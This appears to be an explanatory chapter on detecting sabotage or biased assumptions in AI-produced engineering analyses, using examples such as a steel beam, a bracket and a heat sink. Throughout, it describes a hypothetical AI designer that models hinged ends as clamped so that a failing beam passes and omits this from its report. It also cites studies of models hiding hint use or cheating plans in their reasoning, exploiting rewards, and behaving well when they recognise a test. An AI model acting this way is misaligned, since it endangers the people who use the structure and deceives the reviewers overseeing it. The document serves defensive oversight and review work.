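### Should honest choices lean both ways?

A longer list of choices allows a stronger test. Suppose that the reviewer finds 12 points at which the AI designer had more than one defensible option, and works out which way each choice moved the utilisation. If honest choices were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that all 12 would be favourable is

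(1/2)¹² = 1/4096

Ten or more of the 12 choices would be favourable by chance about 2% of the time. The reviewer has to fix the list of choices before working out which way each one shifts the result, because anyone looking for bias could otherwise pick 12 favourable choices from a longer list.

Real choices, unlike coin tosses, are often linked. An engineer who decides that one joint is stiff will probably treat similar joints the same way. If the 12 choices follow from only three decisions, the chance that all 12 are favourable is 1 in 8. Honest choices can also favour one side. If the software's default settings happen to be favourable and engineers keep them 80% of the time, the chance of 12 out of 12 is 0.8¹², or about 1 in 15.

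The contests show that honest errors can lean one way. Of the 20 Sandia teams that predicted the force at 1 mm, 15 predicted too little. If each team had been equally likely to predict too much or too little, 15 or more would have predicted too little only about 2% of the time, though the teams weren't fully independent, because seven came from one university course and shared some information. The airliner simulations also shared an error, predicting too much lift near the back edge of the outer wing. *DrivAerML* (2024) reports that at a workshop on car aerodynamics, every simulation that directly computed the larger eddies overestimated the drag.

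The result can also depend on which quantity the reviewer picks. Eight of the ten simulations of the Glasgow fire underestimated the heat release, which makes a fire look milder than it is. But five of the same ten predicted flashover too early, and the other five predicted it too late or not at all.

Unlike these teams, a designer needs the design to pass, which biases the analysis even when the designer is honest. Engineers tend to re-examine a failing result more closely than a passing one, and they relax overly cautious assumptions until the part passes. An AI designer that compares many shapes will also tend to choose those whose performance its model overestimates, as when GPT-6 Astra moved a link in the stent away from an artificial load.

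A reviewer who sees only designs that pass faces a further difficulty. In the bracket example, every false pass has four favourable choices out of four, whether they came from luck or from sabotage, so the reviewer can't infer the cause from the pattern. However, an honest analyst would pass one in 16 such brackets, while a biased one could pass them all. The test is therefore more useful across many designs by the same AI designer, including those it rejected.

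The reviewer also needs to know how often honest engineers choose the favourable option. Many are trained to err on the safe side, which would make 12 favourable choices out of 12 more suspicious than the coin-toss figure suggests. If honest engineers took the favourable option only 30% of the time, that result would happen about once in two million analyses. A firm could measure the rate by asking several engineers to make the same 12 choices separately for a similar part.

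Even a well-calibrated test misses a saboteur who biases only one decisive choice. Clamping the ends of the beam lowers its utilisation from 1.09 to 0.73, so the other 11 choices can be honest and the count of favourable choices would look normal. The reviewer should also rank the choices by their effect and compare the largest ones with the drawings and requirements, which would expose the clamped ends. This comparison doesn't help when no document specifies the value.

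### Falsification and honest error

A one-sided pattern can show that an analysis is biased, but most rules on dishonesty also depend on the author's state of mind. US federal rules on research misconduct define falsification as manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record does not accurately represent the research. They exclude honest error and differences of opinion. A finding of misconduct requires that the person departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Investigators must show that all this is more likely than not.

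Courts similarly distinguish honest mistakes from fraud. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of an English tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, but it still needed official consent, which it failed to get for most of its lines. The House of Lords found no fraud because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote. To be liable for fraud, they must have known the statement was false, not believed it, or not cared whether it was true. Negligence is easier to prove because it requires only a failure to take reasonable care. A criminal conviction for fraud also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

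The one-sidedness test usually cannot meet even the "more likely than not" standard on its own, because sabotage is probably rare. Suppose that 1% of analyses are sabotaged and that all of those have 12 favourable choices out of 12. If honest choices are like coin tosses, an analysis with 12 favourable choices has a 98% chance of being sabotaged. If honest engineers choose the favourable option 80% of the time, the chance is only 13%.

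Cases against people are often decided by admissions, messages and altered documents instead. Aneha confessed, whereas the Fukuoka designer's denial left his intentions unsettled.

### What intent could mean for an AI

An AI system is not a legal person, so a court would ask about the people around it. Someone may have told the system to produce a passing result by any means, or an engineer may have signed the analysis without checking it. Signing without caring whether the analysis is right comes close to the recklessness described in *Derry v Peek*.

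A client deciding whether to keep using the AI designer can work with a narrower definition of sabotage that doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious. By this definition, the AI sabotaged the beam analysis if it had the information that the ends were hinged, modeled them as clamped because that would produce a pass, and left this out of the report. The log shows whether the AI opened the joint drawing, although it could have misread the drawing. Comparing the log with the report shows what the AI left out, but it is much harder to establish why it modeled the ends as clamped.

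Some cases would remain unclear even with complete records. If a developer trained a model on thousands of design tasks and rewarded it whenever the part passed analysis, the model might learn to assume overly stiff supports without representing that assumption as wrong. The resulting beam would be as weak as a sabotaged one, but the model's behavior would be closer to exploiting the reward than to sabotage.

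### Reading the AI's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can be the most direct evidence of intent. It is close to a confession if the AI writes that a beam's ends are hinged, calculates a utilisation of 1.09, and then proposes modelling the ends as clamped so that the reviewer will approve the beam.

A clean reasoning record is much weaker evidence. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI researchers found the same year that penalising a model in training for writing about its plans to cheat could lead it to keep cheating without writing the plans down. Developers who want reasoning records to remain useful as evidence therefore have good reason not to penalise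 models for what they write there. Many commercial products also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the relevant line.

A record can also look worse than it is. "Try clamped ends and see if it passes" may be the start of an ordinary comparison, so the reviewer has to check what the AI designer did next and what it reported. Its later explanations are less useful, as Claude's defence of the graphene result showed.

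### Running the same AI again

When the designer is an AI, investigators can often restore the same model, instructions and files, change one fact, and see whether the choice changes. This experiment would be impossible with a person. Investigators could not wipe Aneha's memory and ask him to calculate the same building again without pressure from a client.

For the beam, the fact to change is whether the honest answer passes. At the original load of 20 kN/m, the hinged beam fails. At 15 kN/m, its utilisation is 0.82, so the AI designer has no need to clamp the ends. Suppose that investigators run each version 20 times, because the model's choices vary from run to run:

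| Load | Hinged beam | Runs with clamped ends if it is a habit | Runs with clamped ends if it depends on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kN/m | Fails (1.09) | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 15 kN/m | Passes (0.82) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The habit might come from misreading the drawing or copying a standard model. If the load made no difference, the chance of a split as uneven as 18 to 2 would be less than one in a million. If each run took as long and cost as much as Wilke's bracket analysis, all 40 would take about 15 hours one after another and cost about $40.

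Even a clear result wouldn't prove sabotage, since the AI Scientist v2's choices also followed the test scores, with no sign that this was deliberate. An honest engineer may refine a model only when the simple version fails, so investigators need to look at what changed. Adding a calculated joint stiffness and reporting it is normal engineering, but modelling a joint as fully clamped when the drawing shows it as hinged is not.

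Investigators could get more evidence by telling the AI designer in half of the runs that an independent engineer will rebuild the model, and in the other half that nobody will check it. More errors in the unchecked runs might only mean that the AI, like a person, works less carefully when nobody will check. But carelessness should also produce some errors that make the beam look too weak. If nearly all the extra errors help the beam pass, bias is a better explanation.

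These reruns have limits. The model may recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could in the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, and behave well because of it. The developer may have updated or withdrawn the version that produced the original design. A long project is also hard to recreate, because an early message or failed run may have influenced a choice made days later. If the model's behaviour changes with the verdict, that is strong evidence against it, but even a model that behaves consistently in 40 runs could act differently in a rare situation.

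### Acting without proof

The alternative is to leave intent aside and reject or correct any analysis that makes a design look safer than it is. The reviewer of the beam then only has to show that the drawing has hinged ends and the model doesn't. Japan's authorities took this approach when they banned the use of the weakest buildings based on their recalculated strength.

Correcting the analysis without trying to prove intent is also faster. A misconduct case can take months, and the builder needs a decision about the beam now. Reviewers may find it easier to raise a problem if doing so isn't an accusation, and the AI designer's operator has less reason to contest the correction.

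Defensible choices need a slightly different rule, because none of the four choices for the bracket contradicts a drawing. The client and reviewer can agree on a baseline value for each choice and require the AI designer to justify any departure that helps the part pass. At the baseline values, the bracket has a utilisation of 1.20 and fails. If the reviewer instead replaced each choice with one that raises the utilisation by 7%, the result would be 1.20 × 1.07⁴ = 1.57, and the designer would have to make the part much stronger than it needs to be.

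The main objection is that correcting the analysis leaves a saboteur in place to try again. Suppose an AI designer sabotages 20 designs and review has a 90% chance of catching each attempt. If the reviewer only corrects what they find, two unsafe designs will get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is 88%. If the client stops using the AI designer after the first catch, that chance drops to 10%, because the first attempt would have to succeed. Corrections could also show a saboteur what reviewers notice, if it remembers them or its developer trains it on them.

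This objection is serious, but it doesn't mean the client needs proof of intent before acting. Courts demand strong proof partly because convicting an innocent person is a grave injustice. Suspending software by mistake mainly wastes time and money, and much weaker evidence can therefore justify a suspension.

Recording every error and its direction is a better response than suspending the AI designer after any error. Ordinary mistakes are common, as the Japanese surveys found, so a client who suspended every designer, human or AI, after an error would soon have none left. If 15 of an AI designer's first 20 errors made designs look safer, that would justify tighter checks and a set of reruns. It would not justify an accusation, because the Sandia teams' honest errors were just as lopsided, although most of theirs made the part look weaker.

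If the reruns show that the AI designer's supports depend on whether the part passes, the client should stop using it for safety-critical work, even if nobody can say what it intended. The replacement must not run on the same underlying model, which may be sold under several product names. The client also has to recheck the designs the AI has already produced, as the Japanese authorities did with Aneha's projects.

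## Does changing the assumptions reveal a margin that was tuned to pass?

Changing the assumptions can show that a pass depends on a doubtful value, but it rarely shows that someone chose the value to make the design pass. In this method, called sensitivity analysis, the reviewer reruns the supplied analysis with other credible loads, stiffnesses or material values and checks whether the design still passes. It is useful when no document establishes the right value, because the reviewer needs to know only the range it could fall in.

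### One assumption at a time

The simplest approach is to change one value and leave the rest alone. To compare assumptions measured in different units, analysts use the relative sensitivity:

S = (∂U/∂x) × (x/U) ≈ (% change in U) / (% change in x)

Here U is the utilisation and x is the assumption. For the 6 m steel beam with hinged ends, S is 1 for the load, 2 for the span, and −1 for the yield strength. A 1% error in the span therefore changes the utilisation twice as much as a 1% error in the load. But the reviewer also has to consider how uncertain each value is. If the load could be 10% higher and the span only 0.5% longer, the load could raise the utilisation by 10%, while the span could raise it by only 1%.

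The formula is not useful when the assumed value is zero. A perfect hinge has no rotational stiffness, so x and S are both 0, even though clamping the ends lowers the utilisation from 1.09 to 0.73. For an assumption like this, the reviewer has to try values across the whole range.

Changing one value at a time can also make a tuned analysis look robust. Four favourable choices, each worth 7%, lowered the bracket's utilisation from 1.20 to 0.90. If the reviewer reverses any one of them, the utilisation rises only to 0.97, so the bracket passes all four tests. If the reviewer reverses any two together, it rises to 1.04 and the bracket fails.

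Many researchers still test sensitivity by changing one assumption at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed 65 engineering papers, most of them with nonlinear models, in which the effect of one assumption can depend on the others. Of the 65, 16 changed one assumption at a time and 38 used global methods, which vary the assumptions together. In energy research, the two approaches were about equally common.

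### Several assumptions together

The processor and heat sink example shows what a combined test adds. The processor must stay below 85 °C. The AI designer's model gives 81.3 °C for air at 40 °C, a contact resistance of 0.10 K/W and a heat-transfer coefficient of 40 W/m²K. Suppose the air could be 3 °C warmer or cooler, the contact resistance 0.03 K/W higher or lower, and the coefficient anywhere from 36 to 44 W/m²K.

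| Assumptions changed | Processor temperature |
|---|---|
| None | 81.3 °C |
| Air at 43 °C | 84.3 °C |
| Contact resistance of 0.13 K/W | 84.3 °C |
| Coefficient of 36 W/m²K | 84.7 °C |
| Any two of these | 87.3–87.7 °C |
| All three | 90.7 °C |

The last row is the worst credible corner, where every assumption takes its least favourable credible value. With 12 uncertain assumptions there are 2¹² = 4,096 corners, and running them all would take about two months at 22 minutes per run, the time for Wilke's bracket. A reviewer can usually find the worst corner much faster by changing each assumption in both directions, noting which direction reduces the margin, and then running the harmful values together. That takes 26 runs, including the original, or less than ten hours.

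This shortcut fails if the harmful direction for one assumption depends on the value of another, or if the worst value lies inside a range. For example, wind might push a pipe back and forth at 20 Hz when the pipe's natural frequency could be anywhere from 15 to 25 Hz. The pipe may look safe at both ends of that range but resonate at 20 Hz, so the reviewer also needs some runs in the middle.

Assumptions rarely all turn out badly at once, so a reviewer can use sampling to estimate the probability that the design fails. The reviewer gives each assumption a probability distribution, then repeatedly draws a random value for each and runs the model. The share of runs in which the design fails is the estimate. For the heat sink, if the three assumptions are independent and every value in each range is equally likely, the processor overheats in about 12% of cases.

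The meaning of that 12% depends on whether the uncertain quantity varies or is fixed but unknown. Air temperature varies from day to day, so a given processor overheats on some days and not on others. The heat-transfer coefficient has one true value that nobody knows yet, and if that value is 36, every unit sold runs hot. For a fixed unknown like this, it makes more sense to require a pass at the worst credible value than to average over the range.

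Estimating a small failure probability takes many runs. If none of 300 samples fails, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the failure probability is below about 1%. To estimate a probability near the European target of one in 14,000 with a standard error of 10%, the reviewer would need about 1.4 million samples, which would take nearly 60 years at 22 minutes per run, one run at a time. Reviewers therefore run the samples through a hand formula or a quick approximation fitted to a few dozen full runs, and test the approximation against further full runs near the limit. They should also sample the actual loads and strengths. The design values already contain safety factors, so adding scatter to them would count the same uncertainty twice.

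### How stiff must the beam's supports be?

When one assumption dominates, the reviewer can ask what value it must have for the design to pass. For the beam, that assumption is the rotational stiffness k of the joints, which is the moment needed to turn each joint by one radian.

A hinged end rotates by wL³/(24EI) under the load, where EI is the beam's bending stiffness. A moment M at both ends turns each end back by ML/(2EI), and the joint supplies M = k × rotation. Solving these together gives

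End moment = (wL²/12) / (1 + 2EI/(kL))

Midspan moment = wL²/8 − end moment

The combination kL/EI compares the stiffness of the joint with that of the beam, and it has no units.

| kL/EI | End moment | Midspan moment | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect hinge) | 0 | 90 kNm | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 kNm | 87.1 kNm | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 7.8 kNm | 82.2 kNm | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 12 kNm | 78 kNm | 0.95 |
| 6 | 45 kNm | 45 kNm | 0.55 |
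| Infinite (clamped) | 60 kNm | 30 kNm | 0.73 |

The beam passes once each end takes 7.75 kNm, so kL/EI must exceed about 0.30. If the beam is 250 mm deep, this requires a joint stiffness k of about 450 kNm per radian. The reviewer can then check whether the joint on the drawing is that stiff, rather than argue about whether it is "pinned" or "fixed". The column must be stiff enough too, because a rigid joint on a slender column still rotates.

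The usual joint labels don't settle the matter. Under the Eurocode rules in IDEA StatiCa's *Joint classification (EN)*, a help page for joint-design software, a joint counts as pinned if kL/EI is 0.5 or less. A joint at 0.4 meets that limit, yet it would bring the beam's utilisation down to 0.97. New Steel Construction explains that the code lets engineers assume perfect hinges or perfectly rigid joints only if the joint's real behaviour has no significant effect. Ignoring the stiffness is safe for the bending of this beam, since doing so only raises the calculated utilisation, but relying on it requires proof.

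That proof may be hard to get. In *Joint stiffness calculation* (Henderson, 2020), an engineer at the Steel Construction Institute notes that the UK annex to the code discourages calculating joint stiffness and relies on joint types that have worked before. An AI designer that claims a kL/EI of 0.35 for a British building therefore departs from normal practice, and does so by enough to make a failing beam pass. The value may still be right, and a test on a similar joint could settle the question.

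### Results that crowd just inside a limit

One sign of tuning is a pass that becomes a fail under small, credible changes to the assumptions. Another is an unusual number of results just inside the limit, which shows up only across many designs. Nobody seems to have published such a count for engineering simulations, but regulators and economists have found the pattern in other kinds of tests.

French homes get an energy rating from A to G, calculated from details that an assessor enters, such as insulation and heating. France's council of economic advisers (CAE, 2024) examined nearly 13 million ratings and found peaks in the number of homes on the favourable side of several class limits. In 2021 the government moved the limit between D and E from 231 to 250 kWh per square metre a year, and the limit between F and G from 451 to 420. Peaks then appeared at the new limits, where there had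 been none before. The homes had not changed to match the new limits, so the limits must have influenced the ratings.

CAE estimated that assessors had manipulated 3.9% of ratings before the 2021 reforms and 1.7% afterwards. The reforms made ratings legally binding and replaced two calculation methods with one, and the data can't show which change helped more. France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, used the lower figure to estimate that about 68,000 ratings a year were suspect. Its report *La mise en œuvre du diagnostic de performance énergétique* (2025) blames uncertain inputs more than the calculation, which approved software does automatically. One expert told the court that a single wrong entry for the heating system could shift a home's result by 74 kWh, more than the 70 kWh width of class C or D. The court also criticised the government for trying to improve the ratings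 without first studying how sensitive they were to wrong inputs.

Car emissions tests in New York provide stronger evidence of cheating, because the timing rules out repairs, the main innocent explanation. The state tightened two of its exhaust limits for older cars on 1 April 2003. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder (2012) looked at cars that would have passed under the old limits but should have failed under the new ones, and found that about half passed anyway. The shift happened within a day, too soon for owners to have repaired so many cars. Owners also had little reason to repair a car before its first test, because a retest after repairs was free.

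The inspectors could do this easily because they could abort the first test up to twice without reporting it, and by then they knew how close the car was to failing. An AI designer that can make unlogged runs has the same opportunity.

The same kind of pattern in Irish home energy ratings may be mostly honest. Collins and Curtis (2018), in *Bunching of residential building energy performance certificates at threshold values*, studied homes whose owners had received grants for energy improvements. Ratings clustered just inside the class limits after the work but not before it, and about 4.5% of assessments fell in these clusters. Assessors see the rating change as they type, so they could adjust an entry until the home moves up a class, but they could equally tell the owner that fitting a few low-energy bulbs would be enough to move it up.

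Low-energy lighting was the only input that clearly jumped at the class limits, and no particular assessors stood out. Collins and Curtis therefore think that owners were making real improvements to reach a better class, although they had no inspections to confirm this. Hyland, Alberini and Lyons (2016) studied the Irish system and concluded instead that assessors were probably being lenient to win repeat business. The shape of the distribution isn't enough to settle which explanation is right, and doing so would require visiting the homes and counting the bulbs.

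### Why a thin margin proves nothing

Good engineers also design close to the limit. *Best Practice for Designing Low Embodied Carbon Steel Buildings*, by Balan, Brown and colleagues, tells designers to keep utilisation "as close to 1.0 as possible", because unused steel adds embodied carbon as well as cost. An AI designer that followed this advice perfectly would produce hundreds of parts at 0.99 without distorting any assumptions.

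Human designers rarely get that close to the limit. Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, studied more than 10,000 beams in 23 British buildings and found an average utilisation below 50%. A reviewer used to such buildings may find an AI designer's small margins alarming even when they are small only because a computer has time to work on every beam.

The utilisations to expect from honest optimisation depend on how finely the designer can adjust the part. A machined bracket can have any thickness, so every result could land at 0.99, but standard steel beams come in fixed sizes. If each size is 25% stronger than the last, choosing the lightest beam that passes should give utilisations spread between 0.8 and 1, with only about 9% above 0.98. If 40 out of 100 such beams were above 0.98, the choice of beam size would not explain it, and the reviewer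 should look for something else the designer had been adjusting.

A reviewer can learn more from the inputs than from the margins, because tuning an analysis changes its assumptions, while honestly optimising a part does not. The reviewer can therefore do what the Irish study did and check whether any input changes sharply among designs near the limit. For example, the AI designer might count joint stiffness in 15% of its beams overall but in 75% of those that pass by less than 3%. This could still be honest, but the reviewer would know to check the joint drawings for those beams first.

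Relaxing assumptions can also be honest if the designer declares it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering found that choosing the lightest adequate beams would save 26.5% of the steel in their case studies. The saving rose to about a third when they also lowered the minimum natural frequency for the floors from the usual 4 Hz to 3 Hz and used an average value for the steel's strength. They stated both changes openly, so readers can accept or reject them. Hiding the same changes in the set-up of a supplied analysis would be a serious problem.

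A thin margin makes any error more dangerous. If a designer wrongly models a beam's ends as clamped and gets a utilisation of 0.50, the real figure is 0.75 and the beam is still adequate. If the calculated utilisation is 1.0, the same error leaves the beam overloaded by about half. Tightly optimised designs should therefore be checked more closely, whether or not anyone suspects the designer of dishonesty.

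### What varying the assumptions cannot reveal

Sensitivity analysis tests only the model that the designer built. A reviewer could have varied the snow load and steel strength in the Hartford roof model without learning that the outer bars lacked bracing, because the model left out the members involved. Varying the inputs also won't reveal the effect of a load case that nobody included, or a kind of failure, such as buckling, that the model doesn't compute.

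Changing the assumptions also fails to reveal an error shared by every run, because the results can respond sensibly to each change even when the baseline is wrong. The Sleipner model gave only 53% of the correct shear force in the tricell walls. If a reviewer had raised the water pressure by 10%, the computed shear force would have risen by 10%, as it should, but would still have been barely half the true value.

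A sensitivity study that the AI designer ran itself needs the same scrutiny as the rest of its analysis. The designer can vary ten assumptions that hardly matter, leave the joint stiffness unchanged, and truthfully report that the design passed every time. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that agencies ask for both a sensitivity analysis and a discussion of what the model includes and excludes, which would at least make such an omission easier to notice.

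### Who sets the ranges, and when

The ranges can matter more than the calculations. The heat sink's calculated chance of overheating was about 12%. If the AI designer proposed ranges half as wide, it would fall to about 0.4% with the same model, central values and solver, and a check of the arithmetic would find no error.

Sensitivity auditing extends the usual tests to questions like this. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) proposed it for the models behind government policy. It covers the whole modelling process, including who does the checking, and one concern is that people can understate or exaggerate uncertainty to suit a conclusion. Reviewers can do this as well as designers. Almost any design fails if a reviewer varies its assumptions widely enough, so an overcautious reviewer could reject good work.

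The reviewer should take the range for each assumption from outside sources, such as climate records and data sheets, and write it down before seeing any results. Where no source exists, two engineers can propose ranges independently, and the reviewer can use the wider one. The reviewer should also record which assumptions can vary together. For example, a fan can be dusty on a hot day.

The order matters because knowing the result makes some values look more reasonable than others. A reviewer who has seen only the drawing of the beam's joint might write down a range of 0 to 0.2 for kL/EI, and the beam fails across that whole range. If the same reviewer already knew that 0.30 was enough for the beam to pass, and a builder was waiting for an answer, they might well decide that 0.35 was credible.

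## What can be checked without repeating the analysis?

Without building a new model, a reviewer can check whether the forces, flows and heat in a supplied analysis balance, and can sometimes prove that a part is strong enough. These checks take far less work than a second analysis and don't require trusting the AI designer. But most of them cannot reveal a wrong load or material value, so the reviewer still has to take those values from the client's documents.

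### Forces and heat that have to balance

The supports of the 6 m steel beam must push up with 120 kN in total, because the load pushes down with 120 kN. The moments have to balance too. With hinged ends, midspan carries the full 90 kNm, and joints that resist rotation only move part of it to the ends, so

End moment + midspan moment = 90 kNm

The end and midspan moments must add up to 90 kNm for any mesh, any steel and any joint stiffness. If the two ends differ, the reviewer uses the average of their moments. A report that describes the ends as hinged and gives a midspan moment of 60 kNm must be wrong, because 30 kNm is missing. A model with clamped ends has 60 kNm at the ends and 30 kNm at midspan, which add up to the correct total.

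Space engineers use a longer list of such tests. ECSS's *Structural finite element models* (2008), a standard from a body that includes the European Space Agency, requires analysts to compare the model's mass and centre of gravity with the expected values, and the reactions with the loads. They also put the solver's displacements back into the equation KU = F, where K is the stiffness matrix, U the displacements and F the loads, and calculate the leftover force. The work of the leftover forces should typically be less than one part in 100 million of the work of the loads. Multiplying K by U takes much less computing than solving for U.

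Another of the standard's tests looks for hidden supports. The analyst removes the listed supports and moves the whole model by 1 m without deforming it. This should store no energy, and the typical limit is 0.001 J. Suppose the beam model contained an unlisted spring under midspan with a stiffness of 1,000 kN/m. If the beam is 250 mm deep, the spring would carry about 25 kN and lower the utilisation from 1.09 to about 0.69. But moving the model by 1 m would store 500,000 J in the spring. The upward forces at the two listed supports would also total only 95 kN instead of 120 kN.

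Analysts can also give every part of the model the same material, heat it evenly by 100 °C and let it expand freely. ECSS gives a typical limit of 0.01 MPa for the resulting stress. A higher value suggests that something in the model, such as a rigid link, adds stiffness that the real structure may not have. A model with clamped ends passes all of these tests if it lists the clamps as supports.

In a steady flow, the mass and energy that enter the model must equal the mass and energy that leave it. Suppose that a fan blows 20 litres of air per second, or about 0.0225 kg, over the heat sink of the 100 W processor. Warming 1 kg of air by one degree takes about 1,000 J, so the air must leave warmer by

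100 / (0.0225 × 1,000) ≈ 4.4 °C

If the simulation shows 2.2 °C, either half the heat is missing or the model has twice as much air. The choice of turbulence model doesn't change the 4.4 °C, but it does affect the processor's temperature, and a balance can't show whether that temperature is right. The graphene simulation had an almost perfect mass balance even though the graphene in it covered the copper about 200 times too fast.

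### Hand calculations and extreme cases

A reviewer can catch the clamped ends with a hand calculation, as long as they take the supports from the drawing. They can calculate the sag as well as the moment. Under the design load, a beam 250 mm deep sags by 5wL⁴/(384EI), or about 37 mm, if its ends are hinged, and by about 7 mm if they are clamped. A reviewer who finds 7 mm in the results knows, before opening the model, that it holds the beam's ends too stiffly.

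When nobody knows the true value, the reviewer can calculate the extremes. With hinged ends, the beam's moment is 90 kNm at midspan and 0 at the ends, and with clamped ends it is 30 kNm at midspan and 60 kNm at the ends. Any pair of equal joints gives moments within these ranges, so a beam that can carry 90 kNm at midspan, with joints that can carry 60 kNm, is strong enough in bending for any such pair. The reviewer has to bound each moment separately because the utilisation can fall outside the range between its values at the two extremes. It is 1.09 with hinged ends and 0.73 with clamped ends, but falls to 0.55 in between.

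Extreme cases also work for shapes that have no formula of their own. Suppose that a slender bracket arm carries 2 kN at its tip, 100 mm from the wall, and that its cross-section is 40 mm wide and 14 mm deep with several cut-outs. A solid bar of the same width and depth would have a bending stress of

σ = 6 × 2,000 × 100 / (40 × 14²) ≈ 153 MPa

The cut-outs can only increase this stress, so a supplied analysis that reports a peak of 120 MPa must contain an error. A reported peak of 180 MPa would be possible but could still be wrong.

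Rough estimates cannot catch small biases. An estimate accurate to within 20% would expose the clamped ends, which lower the beam's stress by a third. It would not expose any one of the four 7% choices in the bracket example, but it might expose all four together, because they lower the result by 25%.

### A proof of strength that the reviewer can check

For some structures, the AI designer can supply a proof of strength that doesn't depend on the solver. The proof uses the lower-bound theorem of plasticity, which applies to ductile structures, whose parts deform a long way before they break. Under this theorem, a structure will not collapse if there is a set of internal forces that balances the loads and nowhere exceeds the structure's capacity. These don't have to be the forces that really occur, because a section that reaches its capacity keeps carrying that much while it deforms, and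 any further load moves to sections with spare capacity.

A list of such forces works as a certificate. The reviewer checks that the forces balance and compares each one with the capacity of its section. A three-dimensional frame with 200 joints has 1,200 balance equations, six per joint, and a short script can check them in less than a second. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the designer found the forces, including which program or mesh the designer used.

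The beam reaches its yield strength at a moment of 350 cm³ × 235 MPa = 82 kNm. Because hinged ends carry no moment, the midspan moment has to be 90 kNm. No other set of forces balances the load, so no certificate exists for a capacity of 82 kNm.

If the designer claims that the ends are fixed, many certificates are possible, such as 10 kNm at the ends and 80 kNm at midspan. But each needs at least 8 kNm at the ends, so the designer must show that the joints can carry that moment. This turns an assumption in the set-up into a claim that the reviewer can check against the joint drawing.

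The reviewer can also prove that a structure is too weak by working through one way it could collapse. Suppose that the hinged beam folds at midspan and sinks there by a small distance δ. The load sinks by δ/2 on average, so it does 120 × δ/2 = 60δ of work. The fold turns through 2δ/3, and at a moment of 82 kNm it absorbs only about 55δ. This is less than the work done by the load, so a beam with this capacity would collapse. *LISA* (Staat and Heitzer, 2001) describes how to turn both kinds of proof into optimisation problems, so that a computer can search for the best certificate or the easiest collapse.

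Before anyone writes a certificate, the client has to specify what counts as capacity. The 82 kNm is the moment at which the steel first yields. A plastic check, which lets yielding spread through the cross-section, would raise the capacity to about 90 to 95 kNm, and the hinged beam would then have a certificate. A published "ultimate" load can turn out to be the load at first yield, as did the 103 kPa published for the steel plate in NAFEMS's *Challenge Problem 2*. The rating allowed for no redistribution of stress, although the plate was ductile.

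The theorem also rules out only collapse, while the beam's requirement is that no steel yields. If the joints are strong but flexible, the steel at midspan may start to yield before the joints take up their share of the moment. The beam would then fail its requirement even though the certificate proves that it won't collapse.

Solid parts such as nozzles need a different kind of analysis. The stresses from ordinary finite elements usually don't balance the loads exactly, as the Sleipner platform showed, so a plot of them can't certify that a part is strong enough, even if every value is below the limit. Ramsay, Maunder and Moitinho de Almeida (2017) describe equilibrium elements, which can supply stresses that balance the loads exactly.

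### Where the lower-bound theorem doesn't apply

The theorem fails for brittle materials such as glass and cast iron, and for brittle joints. Suppose the beam has very stiff joints that can carry 10 kNm but snap beyond that. Because they are so stiff, they would reach 10 kNm at a load of 3.3 kN/m, a sixth of the design load. After they snapped, the ends could carry no moment, and midspan would have to carry 90 kNm at full load. The certificate with 10 kNm at the ends and 80 kNm at midspan would look correct, but the beam would not be strong enough.

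The theorem doesn't cover buckling either, because it assumes that the structure keeps almost the same shape until it collapses. In the Hartford roof, the slender bars could have bowed sideways even if forces within the steel's yield strength could have balanced the snow. The theorem also doesn't cover fatigue. Cracks can grow over millions of load cycles at stresses well below yield, so a vibrating bracket needs a separate fatigue check. For all these structures, the reviewer should ask the designer to explain in writing why the theorem applies.

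### Guaranteed limits on numerical error

A strength certificate doesn't show how accurate the computed stresses are. For heat conduction and ordinary elastic stress, a program can calculate a guaranteed limit on the discretization error, whereas the grid convergence index only estimates it.

The method needs two approximate solutions. In an elastic part, one is a set of displacements that fits the supports, but whose stresses usually don't quite balance the loads. The other is a set of stresses that balances the loads exactly, but that usually doesn't correspond to any possible displacement. Only the exact solution does both. William Prager and John Synge proved in 1947 that the errors of the two approximations are related like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

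(error of the first)² + (error of the second)² = (difference between them)²

The two errors are unknown, but the reviewer can calculate the difference between the two solutions, and neither error can be larger than that difference. The formula measures errors by their energy over the whole part. If the solutions differ by 1% on this measure, each is within 1% of the exact solution, although the stress at a particular point could be off by more.

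Dovelos (2026), in *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models*, built a checker for models of a medical treatment that destroys heart tissue with electric pulses. The equations have the same form as those for heat conduction. The checker uses the solver's voltage and current fields to calculate bounds on the electrode's impedance, or resistance to current, without running the solver. It proved that the impedance in the model was between 93.950274 and 93.950276 ohms. A faster version of the checker takes about a tenth of the solver's time.

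Bounds on local values are wider. On a good mesh, the typical range for the average field in a small ring of tissue was about 2% wide. On a poor mesh, the range next to the electrode ran from 3,306 to 8,027 V/cm. That is too wide to be useful, but it contained the correct value of about 5,670, which the grid convergence index missed. Dovelos also warns that a ring whose average is below the limit can contain points above it. Checking a stress limit that applies at every point would need a stronger kind of bound.

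### The right equations

A guaranteed bound shows that the solution to the stated equations is accurate, but not that those equations describe the real part. The checker reads the equations, dimensions and material values from a written specification, so it matters a great deal who wrote that specification.

The check is much more powerful if that author is independent of the designer. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) planted five one-line errors in a correct solver. One swapped the conductivities of tissue and blood, and another insulated a boundary that the specification grounded, which changed the impedance by only 0.2%. All five versions passed a mesh study, but the checker caught all five. Dovelos also ran the checker on programs written by AI models. One never solved the equation, yet it converged smoothly to an impedance more than a million times too small.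 The checker found that the evidence did not support the result.

If the AI designer writes the specification, the same checker will certify a beam with clamped ends. Dovelos points out that a specification with the wrong units, geometry or conductivity passes as easily as a correct one. The client or reviewer should therefore write the specification from the drawings and requirements.

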